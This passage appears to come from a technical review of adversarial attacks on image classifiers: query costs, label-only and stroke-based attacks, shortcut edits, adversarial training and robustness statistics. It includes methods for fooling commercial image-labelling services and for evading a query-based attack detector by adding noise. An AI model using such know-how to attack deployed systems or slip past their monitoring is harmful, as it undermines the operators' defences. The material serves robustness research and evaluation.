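Let S be the cost of a search that the attacker carries out once, N the number of images attacked afterwards, and u the cost of preparing each image. The cost per image is

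S / N + u.

A gradient attack usually starts afresh on every image, so it has no shared setup (S = 0). Each of its k steps takes one forward and one backward pass, so it uses u = 2k passes per image. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) allowed each attack 2,000 passes, enough for 1,000 ordinary steps.

Hu and Shi's zoom search also starts over for every image. It tries 50 zoom factors, each requiring one query (a forward pass through someone else's model).

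Qraitem and colleagues searched for artefacts that each work on many pictures. Scoring 87,000 artefacts on ten pictures takes 870,000 forward passes, but the artefacts found can then be added to new pictures without further passes. An attacker who already knows a tag that works can skip the search and needs no forward passes.

| Method | S | u | Per image, N = 1 | Per image, N = 1,000 | Per image, N = 100,000 |
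|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known tag | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One gradient step | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Zoom search | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000 gradient steps | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Artefact search | 870,000 | 0 | 870,000 | 870 | 8.7 |

Using the artefact takes less total computation than another method once the number of images, N, exceeds 870,000 divided by that method's computation per image, u. The threshold is 435 images when compared with 1,000 gradient steps per image, 17,400 with the zoom search and 435,000 with a single gradient step. For one image, the artefact search takes by far the most computation.

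The figure of 870,000 passes covers pictures from one class. If the task has four age groups and the attacker wants pictures from the other three labelled "child", each artefact needs 30 test pictures and S rises to 2.61 million. Choosing the best position for an artefact adds more passes, but only for the few that scored well.

If a method works on only a share p of images, the average per success rises from S / N + u to (S / N + u) / p. Hu and Shi's attack worked on 33.7% of photographs for ResNet50, so it took an average of about 148 queries per success. More queries would not have helped with the other photographs, because the search had already tried every zoom factor.

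Some gradient attacks can also be reused. The "toaster" patch, which was made with gradients, works on many pictures, so its computation counts toward the one-time setup (S) rather than the work for each picture (u). S also leaves out human work, such as sorting the features that neural PCA found in ImageNet.

### Query counts in current black-box attacks

An attacker without the model's weights can still search for the kind of small change that a gradient attack makes. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that does this using only the model's predicted labels. Like the fast gradient sign method, it raises or lowers every pixel value by the same amount, but it has to find out by trial which values to raise and which to lower.

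1. Generate a starting pattern from the frequencies in the picture itself, which needs no queries.
2. Find how large the change must be to alter the label.
3. Flip the signs in one block of pixels, and keep the flip if a smaller change is now enough.
4. Repeat with smaller blocks.

Liu and colleagues prove that earlier searches of this type approach the gradient's sign pattern. The attack therefore produces much the same perturbation as a gradient attack would, without computing gradients, and it inserts no shortcut.

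On a ResNet-50, with changes limited to 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, it changed the label of 55.0% of ImageNet pictures within 50 queries and 97.5% within 1,000. The zoom search also takes 50 queries, but it needs scores as well as labels and succeeded less often. But the two methods were tested on different pictures, and zooming adds no noise to a photograph.

Liu and colleagues also attacked image-labelling services from Google, Tencent, Baidu and Imagga. With the same limit on changes to the image, 75% to 100% of attacks succeeded, after about 20 queries on average. Those services choose from many overlapping labels, so some of the new labels may also have been acceptable.

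In *STROKE*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) instead make visible changes by drawing thin coloured rectangles, or strokes, on the picture. From each batch of 25, they keep the stroke that most lowers the original label's score, and they later replace strokes one at a time. The strokes look like scratches and cover only about 1% or 2% of the picture. They are not shortcut edits, because nothing ties them to a class.

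Making a model predict a chosen class is much harder than causing any error. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses only the model's predicted labels and starts from a photograph of the target class. For each pixel value, it records a sign showing whether the photograph is brighter or darker than the picture under attack. It then shifts the whole picture in the direction given by these signs and uses one query to check whether the model now predicts the target class. If not, it rotates, crops or recolours the photograph and tries again. Once a direction works, it flips blocks of signs to make the change smaller.

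In a preliminary test on ImageNet, photographs of the target class gave a usable direction 10.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for photographs of other classes. The table compares the attacks on ImageNet.

| Attack | Model | Goal | Query limit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom, Hu and Shi | ResNet-50 | Any wrong label | 50 | 33.7% |
| Labels only, Liu and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Any wrong label | 50 | 55.0% |
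| Labels only, Liu and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Any wrong label | 1,000 | 97.5% |
| Strokes over 2%, Gupta and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Any wrong label | 5,000 | 96.8% |
| Strokes over 2%, Gupta and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Random target class | 10,000 | 43.0% |
| Labels only, Yuan and colleagues | DenseNet-121 | Random target class | 5,000 | 40.2% |

The strokes took an average of 700 queries to produce any wrong label and 7,544 to produce a chosen one, counting each failed attack as using the full query limit. Yuan and colleagues' successful attacks took a median of about 645 queries. Their success rate rose to 77.4% when they used 30 photographs of the target class instead of one. But they allowed each pixel value to change by 0.2, a fifth of the full range, and a change that large is easy to see.

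Adding the word "trash" to photographs made CLIP choose "waste container" for nearly every one, without a separate search for each picture. However, the researchers had picked a class for which this worked.

Older query counts are much higher. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues wrote in *Guessing Smart* (2018) that the original label-only method typically needed hundreds of thousands of queries. Their own targeted attack succeeded on 85% of ImageNet pictures within 15,000 queries, with a median of 5,432. It isn't clear from these numbers how many fewer queries targeted attacks now need, because Brunner and colleagues limited the root-mean-square change to 0.05, a quarter of what Yuan and colleagues allowed.

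### Similar models and the risk of detection

A similar model can replace some or all of the queries to the target. In a transfer attack, the attacker runs a gradient attack on their own model and sends only the result to the target, so, as with a known tag, the attack needs no queries before its final use. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches, using a similar model's gradients to suggest directions and the target's labels to correct them. Its method needed fewer queries than 11 other methods.

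Queries cost more when someone else runs the model. In one test on their own hardware, Gupta and colleagues averaged 796 queries and 0.22 seconds per picture, or about 3,600 queries a second. At that speed, 870,000 queries would take around four minutes, though a larger model would need longer. A commercial service with a hypothetical price of $1 per thousand queries would charge $870 for them.

The model's owner may also notice the queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) describes a detector that identified attacks after an average of about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Such a detector might catch a zoom search before it finishes, because the search sends 50 versions of one picture, while an attacker who already knows the tag sends only one.

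However, attacks can sometimes avoid detection. Liu and colleagues tested their attack against Blacklight, which detects many similar queries. Blacklight detected about three quarters of the attacks. When they added random noise to each query, it detected none, and around 42% of attacks succeeded within 100 queries.

### Common errors in comparisons

Suya and colleagues found that researchers often compare attacks that start with different access. In one published comparison, a new attack used four models similar to the target and averaged 1,242 queries, while the older Square Attack used none and averaged 2,317. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four models. They first tried to transfer an adversarial example from those models and ran Square Attack only if that failed, which lowered the average to 117 queries.

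Another mistake is to compare attacks after the same number of steps. One transfer attack reached its target class less than 20% of the time after the usual 40 steps, but nearly 80% of the time when Suya and colleagues ran it for longer. The longer run still took less time than 40 steps of a slower attack. They recommend comparing attacks by running time instead.

Query counts can be misleading in the same way. In the test where Gupta and colleagues' method took 0.22 seconds per picture, it used 796 queries. A competing patch attack called IMPACT used 839 queries but took 22.53 seconds, most of it spent working out what to try next.

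Easy tests also obscure differences between attacks, because almost every attack succeeds when any wrong label counts, the model has no defence and the permitted change is large. When Suya and colleagues halved the permitted change, the success rates of some transfer attacks fell below 60%.

The success rate of shortcut edits on the two-answer smiling task isn't comparable with that of a targeted attack on ImageNet, which must produce one particular label out of 999 wrong ones.

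### What gradient attacks do better

An attacker who has the model's weights can target nearly any class. In Suya and colleagues' targeted tests, the gradient attack succeeded almost immediately on the attacker's own models for every picture, though it often failed on the target model. An attacker using shortcut edits can target only classes that have a strong enough shortcut, and SNAFUE's search found almost no natural patches that reliably made clothing look like traffic.

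Gradient attacks also make much smaller changes than a sticky note or a wide blank border, although some shortcut edits are tiny, such as the three-pixel line on CIFAR-10 pictures.

The best gradient attacks in Cinà and colleagues' tests changed the label of every picture, or almost every one. Any wrong label counted as a success, however large the change to the picture. Even the fast gradient sign method, with a search over step sizes, succeeded on 97.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures after about 40 forward and 20 backward passes. The longer attacks used more computation but found smaller changes.

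Cinà and colleagues scored each attack by how closely it matched the smallest successful change that any attack had found for each picture. No attack matched it in every case. Scores also differed between implementations of the same attack. On ImageNet, one library's version of APGD scored 97.0%, while the original code scored 39.1%.

A gradient attack therefore searches systematically for the worst case, though it may not find it. It searches only among changes within its limit. A limit of 0.05 per pixel value rules out padding the cat photograph, because replacing the garden around the cat with a blank border changes most pixels by far more.

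## Whether retraining removes the weakness

Adversarial training, the usual defence against gradient attacks, covers changes within a limit, and padding the cat photograph exceeds that kind of limit. Engineers can also retrain a model against a particular shortcut they know about. Describing a misleading word in the prompt needs no retraining but helps only partly.

Suppose engineers paste the source tag into pictures of every class and retrain the older horse classifier on them. There are three things they might achieve:

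- The tested edit stops working. Pasting that tag beside a car no longer produces "horse".
- Edits of the same kind stop working. Tags with other wording, in other places, also fail.
- The model relies on core features. It recognises horses by their bodies, so adding hurdles has no effect either.

Repeating the original edit cannot distinguish between these outcomes, because it fails in all of them.

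### Training on gradient-made examples

In adversarial training, a gradient attack alters each batch of pictures, and the model trains on the altered pictures with their correct labels. The aim is to find weights θ that minimise

average over (x, y) of max J(θ, x + δ, y), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The size of the change, ‖δ‖, has three common definitions. The L1 size adds up the absolute changes to all pixels, the L2 size is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the L∞ size is the largest single change.

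An attack that can change each pixel only slightly can't remove a large feature. A field of grass is still visible in the altered training pictures, so it still predicts "cow". Retraining on these pictures therefore doesn't teach the model to stop using the grass, and may teach it to use the grass more.

### Why a limited budget can favour spurious features

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, studied a linear model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. Only the core features determine the number, but the spurious ones are correlated with them. If the model's error on an input is e, the best attack raises it from |e| to

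|e| + ε‖θ‖*,

where ‖θ‖* depends on the attacker's limit. Under an L1 limit it is the largest weight, because the attacker spends the whole budget on that feature. Under L2 it is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Under L∞ it is the sum of the absolute weights, because the attacker can change every feature by ε.

For normally distributed data, the average loss is

(1 − 2/π)σ² + (√(2/π) σ + ε‖θ‖*)²,

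where σ² is the mean squared error without an attack. Adversarial training therefore accepts a larger ordinary error if that makes ‖θ‖* small enough.

An invented example has one core feature and one spurious feature that nearly always equals it. The two sets of weights below make almost the same predictions on ordinary data in this example.

| Weight on core feature | Weight on spurious feature | ‖θ‖* under L1 | ‖θ‖* under L2 | ‖θ‖* under L∞ |
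|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |

Under L1 and L2, using both features protects the model, because an attacker must divide the budget between them to change both. Under L∞, the attacker can change each feature by the full budget, so the model gains nothing by using the second one. But if the spurious feature's values are three times as large, a weight of 1/3 on that feature alone gives the same predictions, and ‖θ‖* under L∞ falls to 1/3.

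Moayeri and colleagues found this pattern when they minimised the loss numerically for two core and three spurious features. Under L1 and L2 limits, raising ε increased the spurious features' share of the squared weights. Under L∞, this happened only after they scaled up the spurious features. They proved the formula for the loss but showed the pattern only in these numerical examples. Their model treats core and spurious features as separate parts of the input, which fits the grass around a cow better than the colour of the cow's coat.

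### Tests on 20 networks

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 ResNets adversarially trained on ImageNet, ten with L2 limits and ten with L∞ limits, on two sets of pictures with swapped backgrounds. ImageNet-9 places objects from nine broad classes on backgrounds from the same class or a random one. Waterbirds places land birds and water birds on land or water, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures. The table shows how many of these networks lost more accuracy from a mismatched background than a network with standard training did.

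| Test | L2 training | L∞ training |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The L2 results fit the theory well. On ImageNet-9, random backgrounds removed 18.9% of the accuracy of the ResNet-50 trained with the largest L2 limit, compared with 9.7% for standard training. The L∞ results are close to an even split, so they give little sign of an effect either way. In some tests of a wider ResNet, L∞ training seemed to reduce reliance on backgrounds, which the theory does not explain.

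Adversarial training also lowered the networks' accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The same L2-trained ResNet-50 scored 56.1%, compared with 75.8% after standard training, and a network that recognises objects less well might depend more on the background. To account for this, Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on other test sets by its ordinary accuracy. Adversarial training left this ratio about the same for pictures with noise or blur, but lowered it for ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed in unusual settings. ObjectNet also has unusual viewpoints and rotations, so backgrounds may not explain the whole fall.

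A shortcut can improve a network's score against gradient attacks. In another experiment, the team tinted CIFAR-10 pictures red or green according to their class. Networks trained with a stronger link between tint and class were more accurate under attack, as long as the test pictures kept that link. A good score on such a test therefore does not mean a network would resist someone who changes the tint.

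### Breaking the link between a feature and a class

Engineers who know the shortcut can edit the training data so that the feature no longer predicts the label. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, calculates the effect for a simple linear classifier with two equally common classes. If a spurious feature agrees with the label in a share ρ of the training examples, its weight is proportional to

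log[ρ / (1 − ρ)].

At ρ = 0.95, the weight on the feature is 2.94. Randomizing the feature in every example lowers ρ to 0.5 and the weight to zero. If the engineers randomize it in only half of the examples, ρ is 0.725 and the weight is 0.97, a third of the original.

Training on trimmed recordings keeps a model from learning silence as a shortcut. *ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025) does the same for background, position and size in photographs. It cuts the object out of each training picture and fills the hole with plausible scenery. During training, it pastes each object at a random place on a background from another picture, so a fox may appear in a cat's usual surroundings.

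In one version, the pasted object is resized to fill the average of its original share of the frame and the removed object's share, varied by up to 30%. This weakens the link between size and class but doesn't remove it. In the constructed example, if the animals are roughly square, cats fill 64% of the frame and foxes 4%. A cat pasted in place of a fox would fill about 34%, as would a fox pasted in place of a cat. But a cat pasted in place of another cat would still fill about 64%, so very large animals would still always be cats. The remaining link would be weaker in real photographs, where sizes overlap more.

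Nauen and colleagues report that this training substantially reduced reliance on background, position and size. It raised a ViT-B's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 69.5% to 75.5% when the other alterations in training were basic, but accuracy stayed at 81.9% with the strongest set.

Altering training images in general ways that don't target the shortcut can make the weakness worse. Fatima and colleagues compared two ResNet-50s, one of them trained with a standard set of strong alterations. That network was more accurate on ordinary photographs (80.3% versus 76.1%) but less accurate on small objects in the corner of a random background (4.5% versus 7.0%).

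Training on the relevant edits worked much better. When the team fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on equal numbers of pictures for every combination of size, position and type of background, the loss from a random background fell from 34 points to 8 for small objects in the centre, and from 17 points to 2 for large ones. The test used new photographs but the same three sizes and two positions as training, so it doesn't show how the network would handle other framings.

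### AutoBackSwap

Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, automate background swapping with a method they call AutoBackSwap.

1. A person marks which squares of a 16-by-16 grid contain the object in a few hundred pictures. For Waterbirds, this took one person just over four hours for 287 pictures.
2. A small network learns from these marks to separate object and background in the rest of the training set.
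3. Another program fills the hole in each background.
4. During training, the software resizes, rotates and moves each object and pastes it onto a random background.

The method was tested on Waterbirds with and without the 240 training pictures whose background does not match the bird. The table shows each ResNet-50's accuracy on its worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

| Training | With the 240 exceptions | Without them |
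|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced data | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Older method with exact outlines of the birds | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | Over 92.7% | 92.2% |

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) retrains a model's last layer, which also reduced reliance on backgrounds in ImageNet. The method needs some pictures that break the link between background and label, whereas AutoBackSwap makes its own.

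On Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds in six settings, AutoBackSwap raised the worst accuracy by about 10 to 38 percentage points in five of six tests and left it almost unchanged in the sixth. On a new set of generated vehicle pictures, it raised the worst accuracy from 9.5% to 87.2%.

Edits of the same kind had largely stopped working, even though the test pictures contained new backgrounds of familiar types, such as other lakes and forests. But the method changes only backgrounds, so it would not remove a shortcut in the object itself. Roder and Schweighofer also warn against assuming that the resulting model is robust in other ways.

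### Reducing one shortcut can expose another

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, tested what happens when training data contain several shortcuts. They made UrbanCars, a dataset of pictures that each show a car in the centre, a background, and another object on the right. The model must classify the car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In the training pictures, the background and the other object each match the car's type 95% of the time. For example, a fire hydrant matches a sedan, and a cow matches a truck.

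The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a ResNet-50 lost when one or both of these did not match. Group DRO trains a model with most weight on the group of pictures with the highest loss, and it requires group labels. CutMix pastes a piece of one training picture into another.

| Training | Mismatched background | Mismatched object | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
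| CutMix | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both kinds of label | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Training against the background more than doubled the loss from a mismatched object, and training against the object doubled the loss from a mismatched background. An attacker who had relied on backgrounds could switch to objects and do better than before.

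On ImageNet, the transparent Chinese watermark described earlier lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. The average probability of "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so most of the new errors were probably other labels. The table shows the effect of retraining the network's last layer on pictures with altered watermarks, textures or backgrounds, with losses in percentage points.

| Altered in training | Loss from watermark | Loss from changed texture | Loss from random background | Gain on "carton" from watermark |
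|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.4 | 69.4 | 5.2 | 30 |
| Watermark | 5.8 | 69.3 | 5.3 | 14 |
| Texture | 25.9 | 64.0 | 5.7 | 36 |
| Background | 25.0 | 68.4 | 4.7 | 36 |
| All three, with Last Layer Ensemble | 6.2 | 61.0 | 3.8 | 10 |

Li and colleagues count every increase as a shortcut made worse, but many of the increases are tiny. The validation set has 50 photographs of cartons, so the rise from 30 to 36 points is a difference of only three photographs. The evidence from UrbanCars is much stronger.

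Their own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each kind of alteration and one for unaltered pictures. Another layer estimates which alteration a new picture resembles and uses that estimate to weight the predictions. When the team removed this layer and averaged the predictions equally, the loss from the watermark rose from 6.2 to 17.8 points. The full method therefore resists watermarks partly by recognising them rather than by relying on core features. It also requires engineers to name the shortcuts in advance.

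Later work, including *MiMu* (2025), has not settled what effect the interaction between shortcuts has. *MiMu* aims to reduce the influence of several shortcuts in transformers rather than eliminate it.

### Why the remaining shortcut does more damage

Alavi explains the UrbanCars pattern with the same linear model. Each feature raises the correct class's score if it matches that class and lowers the score otherwise. The model is right if the total is positive. In the invented example below, the car contributes 2, the background 3 and the object 2.5.

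| Picture | Standard training | Background randomised | Both randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything matches | 7.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Mismatched background | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Mismatched object | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Both mismatched | −3.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

After the engineers randomise the background, the model misclassifies pictures with a mismatched object. The model gives the object no more weight than before, but a matching background no longer makes up for the mismatch. A larger loss of accuracy therefore does not necessarily mean that the model relies more on the remaining shortcut. The worst score still improves at every step, from −3.5 to −0.5 and then to 2.

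The same pattern appeared in deep networks. Alavi trained a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second shortcut. Randomising the background raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on pictures where only the watermark was mismatched fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

Randomising some shortcuts did not protect against the others. In a test with eight planted shortcuts, Alavi randomised four. Accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points on pictures in which only some of the other four were mismatched.

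Faulty edits can also undo the benefit. Alavi randomised only the background, then swapped in a bird of the wrong class in 5% of the edited pictures and kept the old label. Accuracy on the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. In tests with AI-generated edits, a more common fault was changing too little, so only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits switched the background. On UrbanCars, accuracy on the worst group was 20.0% with standard training, 72.0% with generated edits and 94.1% with exact edits.

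### Whether the model relies on core features

According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, most tests of retraining confirm only that a model avoids a known shortcut, not that it uses meaningful features instead. Engineers may also stop retraining too early because their search missed the remaining shortcuts. When Alavi's networks had eight shortcuts, changing one rarely changed the label, because the other seven outweighed it. A search that looked only for changed labels found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while one that measured changes in the score found all eight.

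The best evidence of reliance on core features comes from data in which researchers planted the shortcuts themselves. Alavi added a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint grating to pictures of cats and dogs. A network with standard training scored 0% on its worst group. After training that randomised all four shortcuts, it scored 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone. Nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts in ordinary photographs, and researchers cannot derive one from the training data alone, because the same data can fit different accounts of which features define a class.

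## What a successful or failed edit shows about robustness

Without a complete list of a model's shortcuts, researchers have to judge its robustness from the edits they have tried. A successful edit proves that the model gets that edited input wrong. Claims about the cause of the error, or about other inputs, need more evidence.

### Crediting the shortcut for a changed label

Suppose a model classifies 100 pictures correctly. A shortcut edit changes 40 of the labels, and a control edit to the same pictures changes 25. Disturbing the pictures is enough to cause 25 errors, so the shortcut accounts for at most 15 extra errors, and fewer if the control disturbs the pictures less than the shortcut edit does. This assumes that the control contains none of the shortcut, which may not have been true of the random street patches described earlier.

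Chance also matters with so few pictures. If researchers tried the two edits on separate sets of 100 pictures, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 2 to 28 percentage points. Testing both edits on the same pictures usually narrows the interval. If all 25 pictures that change with the control also change with the shortcut, the interval is about 8 to 22 points.

The new labels provide a further check. The table shows two invented outcomes, both with 40 errors.

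| Edit | Correct label | Target class | Another wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 75 | 2 | 23 |
| Shortcut, outcome A | 60 | 32 | 8 |
| Shortcut, outcome B | 60 | 4 | 36 |

In outcome A, the target class gains 30 pictures although the errors rise by only 15, so the shortcut probably also redirected pictures that the control had sent to other wrong classes. In outcome B, the target class gains only two pictures, so most of the extra errors look like damage that the control did not reproduce. Researchers have to name the target class before the test, because with 1,000 classes a few will gain pictures by chance.

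Even a harmless edit can have an attack success rate above zero. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. On 2,140 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, only the adversarially trained network was right. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the photographs from this group and added a similar number of others. The attack success rate would count any new errors from such a crop but not the errors it corrected.

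### What a failed edit rules out

If an edit changes the labels of a share p of all pictures of some kind, the chance that it changes none of n independent pictures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact form for small medical trials in which no patient had a particular side effect.

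| Pictures tested, no label changed | Approximate bound, 3/n | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

The bound applies only to the edit and the kind of picture tested. If 30 of the 300 pictures are night scenes, the bound for night scenes is about 10%. Drug researchers calculate separate bounds for age groups in the same way, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The pictures also have to be independent, because ten frames from one video provide little more evidence than one.

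An attacker can search for pictures that make a system fail, while random tests may miss them. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, imagine a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the fault. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that 90% accuracy under attack doesn't show which pictures are easiest to attack. It proposes that auditors add or alter training samples to expose these weak cases.

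An edit can also fail because it is poorly made. Some defences disrupt the gradients that an attack follows, so the attack fails even though adversarial examples still exist. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) reports that 13 defences published after detailed testing guidelines were, like earlier ones, less robust than claimed. Similarly, a source tag that is too small might fail on a model that relies on tags. Researchers can check for this by trying the edit on a model deliberately trained to use the tag. If it fails there too, the problem is in the edit.

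Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", because a defence succeeds only if no attack gets past it. They want evaluators to adapt their attacks to each defence. After engineers retrain a model on tags in the corner, for example, evaluators should try tags elsewhere.

### Accuracy under a list of edits

Let R(E) be the share of pictures that keep their correct label under every edit in a set E. Adding edits can only lower this share, so if a list A is part of a larger set B,

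R(B) ≤ R(A).

Accuracy under a finite list of edits is therefore an upper bound on accuracy under everything an attacker might do. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that the same holds for gradient attacks, since a stronger attack may exist.

Reporting a separate error rate for each edit makes the bound even looser. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, gives an example with two attacks and two pictures. Each attack fools the model on a different picture, so the model's error rate is 50% under each, but an attacker who chooses the better attack for each picture succeeds on both. With n attacks and n pictures, the error rate under each attack could be only 1/n even though every picture is vulnerable. Goodfellow recommends recording, for each picture, whether any attack worked.

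Suppose that a tag changes the labels of 20 out of 100 pictures, a new background changes 30 and a dark border changes 10. R depends on how much these groups overlap, so the three rates alone don't determine it. If no picture is in more than one group, 60 are vulnerable and R is 40%. If the background group includes every picture in the tag and border groups, only 30 are vulnerable and R is 70%.

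A combination of two edits counts as a separate edit. On UrbanCars, two mismatches together did far more damage than either one alone, so testing only single edits would have missed most of the weakness.

Real attackers can't always try every edit. Goodfellow mentions one who has little time and doesn't know the starting picture in advance. Someone who gets a single chance to stick a note on an object faces the same limits, so the success rate of that one edit describes the threat better than the result for the whole list of edits.

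### Who decides the correct label

The evaluations that Suya and colleagues surveyed assume that the attack leaves the true label unchanged. After a visible edit, people have to check whether that is so, and their answers depend on what they are asked.

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, used 100 handwritten digits that an earlier team had altered to fool a network. In the earlier study, people still gave the digits their original labels. Zhou and Firestone asked 200 people which other digit the network had classified each image as, and 89% of them agreed with the network more often than chance. These results are compatible, because people can see a "4" and also notice that it looks a little like a "7". Only the earlier study tested whether the edits had changed the class.

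Viewing time and image size also matter. Carlini and colleagues note that people with little time to look also seem vulnerable to some adversarial examples. In the padded photograph of the cat, the network receives a cat about 45 pixels wide, while a person looking at the original file may see every whisker. Researchers comparing the perception of people and networks should show both the same pixels, but those testing whether a human supervisor would catch the error should show people what the supervisor would see.

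A picture with two objects may have two correct labels. Asking people separately about the original class and the class the model chose resolves most of these cases.

| Original class visible? | Model's class visible? | How to count the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Error |
| Yes | Yes | Defensible answer, so leave it out |
| No | Yes or no | The edit hid or changed the class, so leave it out |

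For the grey whale with a baseball, people would presumably see a whale and a ball but no shark, so the model's answer, "great white shark", counts as an error. The people judging the pictures shouldn't know the model's answer. They should also judge the control pictures, because removing doubtful pictures from only one group would distort the comparison.

### The best of many attempts

Published examples, such as the traffic light on the bee, are often the most striking ones that a team found. Suppose that someone tries 100 unrelated patches on one picture, and each has an independent 2% chance of changing the label. The chance that at least one works is

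1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87%.

A single picture of this kind is good evidence that the model can fail, but weak evidence about how often or why.

Choosing the best patch also inflates its measured success rate. If ten patches each work on 20% of pictures in the long run, and a team tries each on 50 pictures, the best one will typically seem to work on about 29%, but on new pictures it would work on only about 20%. Researchers can avoid this by choosing patches on one set of pictures and measuring them on another, as Qraitem and colleagues did. Reporting the number of patches tried also helps. An attacker can use the best of many attempts, but only if they can see the model's answers before acting.

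### Features or bugs

Researchers can name the feature behind a shortcut edit, but they disagree about why the faint patterns of gradient attacks work.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace them to features that predict the label but that people don't perceive. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, they define a feature as a function g that gives each picture a number. The feature is useful if the average of y · g(x) is above zero. It is also robust if

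average of [min over δ in Δ of y · g(x + δ)] > 0,

where Δ is the set of changes open to the attacker. A useful feature that fails this condition helps on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can turn it against the correct label.

Their main experiment tested whether such features exist in real data.

1. Train a classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Use a gradient attack to alter each training picture slightly, until the classifier gives it a chosen wrong label.
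3. Relabel the picture with that wrong label. A dog might now have the label "cat", though it still looks like a dog.
4. Train a new classifier on these pictures, then test it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

The new classifier scored 63.3% when the wrong labels were random, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. It scored 43.7% when all images of a class received the same wrong label. In that version, a classifier that learned from the visible objects would misclassify the test images, so this one must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for ordinary pictures.

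Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, changed step 2. His attack looks for an altered picture x′ that minimises

J(f, x′, c*) + average over i of J(fᵢ, x′, y),

where f is the network under attack and the fᵢ are ten networks trained in the same way from different random starting weights. The first term pushes f towards the wrong label, while the second keeps the other ten correct. The table compares this with the standard attack when no pixel value may change by more than 8/255.

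| Measure | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Produces the same wrong label in a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After relabelling, new classifier gives the correct label | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After relabelling, new classifier gives the shifted label | 40.4% | 75.9% |

With Nakkiran's attack, the new classifier learned to recognise the visible objects and gave them the shifted labels. It learned nothing useful about ordinary pictures from the perturbations, which exploited accidents of one trained network. Nakkiran calls these accidents bugs.

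He also built a task with no faint features to learn, telling black squares from white ones. The pictures had slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple rule could withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel value. A ResNet18 was still robust after one pass through the training data, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 fooled it on almost every test picture.

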